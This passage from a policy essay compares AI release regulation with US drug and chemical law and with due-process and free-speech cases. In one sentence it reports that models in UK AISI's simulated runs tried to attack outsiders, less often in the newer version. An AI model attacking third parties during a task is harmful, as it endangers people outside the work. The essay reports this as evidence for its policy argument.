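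The requirement for evidence can also help those who want more regulation. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, sent back the EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated. An AI regulator that approved a risky release might also have to defend its decision in court with evidence.

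Congress made a bigger change for new chemicals by requiring companies to wait for a finding from the EPA. If the agency has too little information, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical, and it can require tests, according to the EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act*. If the agency misses its deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

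GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that the EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time for reviews completed from 2017 to 2022. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays. Ten said the review process had hurt them financially, and four said it had harmed innovation. GAO did not check all their accounts, and the sample was too small to represent the whole industry.

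The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade body, counted 446 new chemicals under review in early 2026. Of these, 409 had been under review for more than 90 days and 307 for at least a year. These counts exaggerate the typical delay, because quick cases leave the queue while slow ones accumulate. Even so, a fee refund has not been enough to make the agency meet its deadlines.

Delay can also increase danger. Six of the manufacturers told GAO that delay gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones, and GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* adds that new chemicals may be safer. The same could happen with AI. In UK AISI's simulated runs, Mythos 5.1 tried to attack outsiders far less often than Mythos 5. A regulator that held up the newer model while customers kept using the older one would have made them less safe. A release rule should therefore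 give priority to a model that replaces a more dangerous one.

The table shows what each law does when nobody can tell whether a product is safe.

| Product | Who must show what | If safety remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | Maker: it is safe and effective | No sale |
| Supplement with established ingredients | Government: it poses an unreasonable risk | Stays on sale |
| Supplement with certain new ingredients | Government: the safety information is inadequate | Government can stop the sale |
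| Existing chemical, before 2016 | EPA: the risk is unreasonable and no milder remedy is adequate | Stays in use |
| Existing chemical, since 2016 | EPA: the risk is unreasonable | Stays in use |
| New chemical, before 2016 | EPA: grounds to intervene in time | Production can start |
| New chemical, since 2016 | EPA: must make a finding first | Ban or limits by order |

These burdens are still politically contested. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken TSCA, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

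### A product without a single use

Product law is a better model than juvenile law because it avoids the main moral problem with the juvenile comparison and its regulators have much more experience with companies' evidence. But drug law depends on a specific intended use, which a general-purpose AI model lacks. The FDA asks whether a drug is safe under the conditions on its proposed label, such as one tablet a day for adults with high blood pressure. A developer could label its model "for office work", pass every test of office work and still sell it to people who use it for hacking.

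A release tier can serve part of the purpose of a drug label by specifying who gets access and with what safeguards. The regulator can then ask whether the model is safe under those terms, whatever people use it for. This question is harder than the FDA's because users may try to turn the model into a weapon, which patients in a drug trial don't do with the drug.

Requiring proof of effectiveness makes even less sense for a general-purpose model. No developer could run a controlled trial for every task, and customers can usually find out for themselves whether a model writes good code. But without evidence of what a release would achieve, the regulator has to guess how much harm a refusal would do.

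Chemical law fits better here, because one chemical can have many industrial uses. The EPA can approve a new chemical on certain conditions and require notice from anyone who wants to make or process it in another way. It also exempts some chemicals from full review if they are made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year, or have low release and low human exposure, but PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, are ineligible. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer serve a small group of vetted users after a light review, require a new application for wider access, and deny the light review to models with certain dangerous abilities.

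Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubted that ordinary licensing would work. People could develop AI with little physical infrastructure, in scattered groups and from separately made parts, and outsiders might not be able to detect harmful features. Scherer instead proposed voluntary certification by a new agency. Companies with certified systems would have limited liability for injuries, while those with uncertified systems would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful.

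Two of those doubts are now weaker for frontier models, because a few companies train them in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. It is still hard to see inside a model. Certification would give developers a reason to produce evidence without giving an agency the power to block them, which should appeal to anyone worried about political favouritism. But Scherer acknowledged that rules applied after harm has occurred might fail when the risk is catastrophic.

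### Could a developer challenge the burden in court?

A developer would have trouble arguing that the burden itself violates due process. In *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a New York rule about people who applied for welfare within 75 days of quitting a job. The state presumed that they had quit to qualify for welfare unless they supplied evidence to the contrary. The court said that outside criminal law, the Constitution does not normally determine who has the burden of persuasion.

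The procedure still has to be fair. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the government's interest. A company whose model is already on sale has a stronger claim to procedural protection than one waiting to launch, because it has customers and contracts to lose.

In an emergency, the government can usually act first and hold the hearing later. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), after officials seized a food supplement because they thought its labelling was misleading. Courts would probably uphold an emergency order against a dangerous model on the same reasoning if a prompt hearing followed. The June letter to Anthropic was harder to justify because it offered no comparable hearing.

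Free speech is a more serious problem for the rule. If courts treated model weights as speech, *Freedman*, the film censorship case, could move the burden of proof to the government. Developers can cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also exchange and study model weights.

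The analogy with source code is imperfect because a programmer can read source code as an explanation of a method, but nobody can read a model's billions of learned numbers that way. The danger comes from running them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule triggered by a model's ability to break into computer networks could be defended on similar grounds.

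That defence might preserve the developer's burden even if weights count as speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that *Freedman*'s requirements do not apply to a park permit system in which officials decide without regard to what speakers intend to say. Publishing a model is not much like holding a rally, so courts might not extend the ruling to model releases. They would be least likely to do so if the trigger concerned political persuasion or misinformation, because officials would then be judging what the model tells people.

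Conditions on hosted models could also face free-speech challenges. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If higher courts decide that such output is protected, an order requiring a filter on particular subjects could be easier to challenge than one limiting the model to vetted users, even though the filter would leave most people much freer to use the model.
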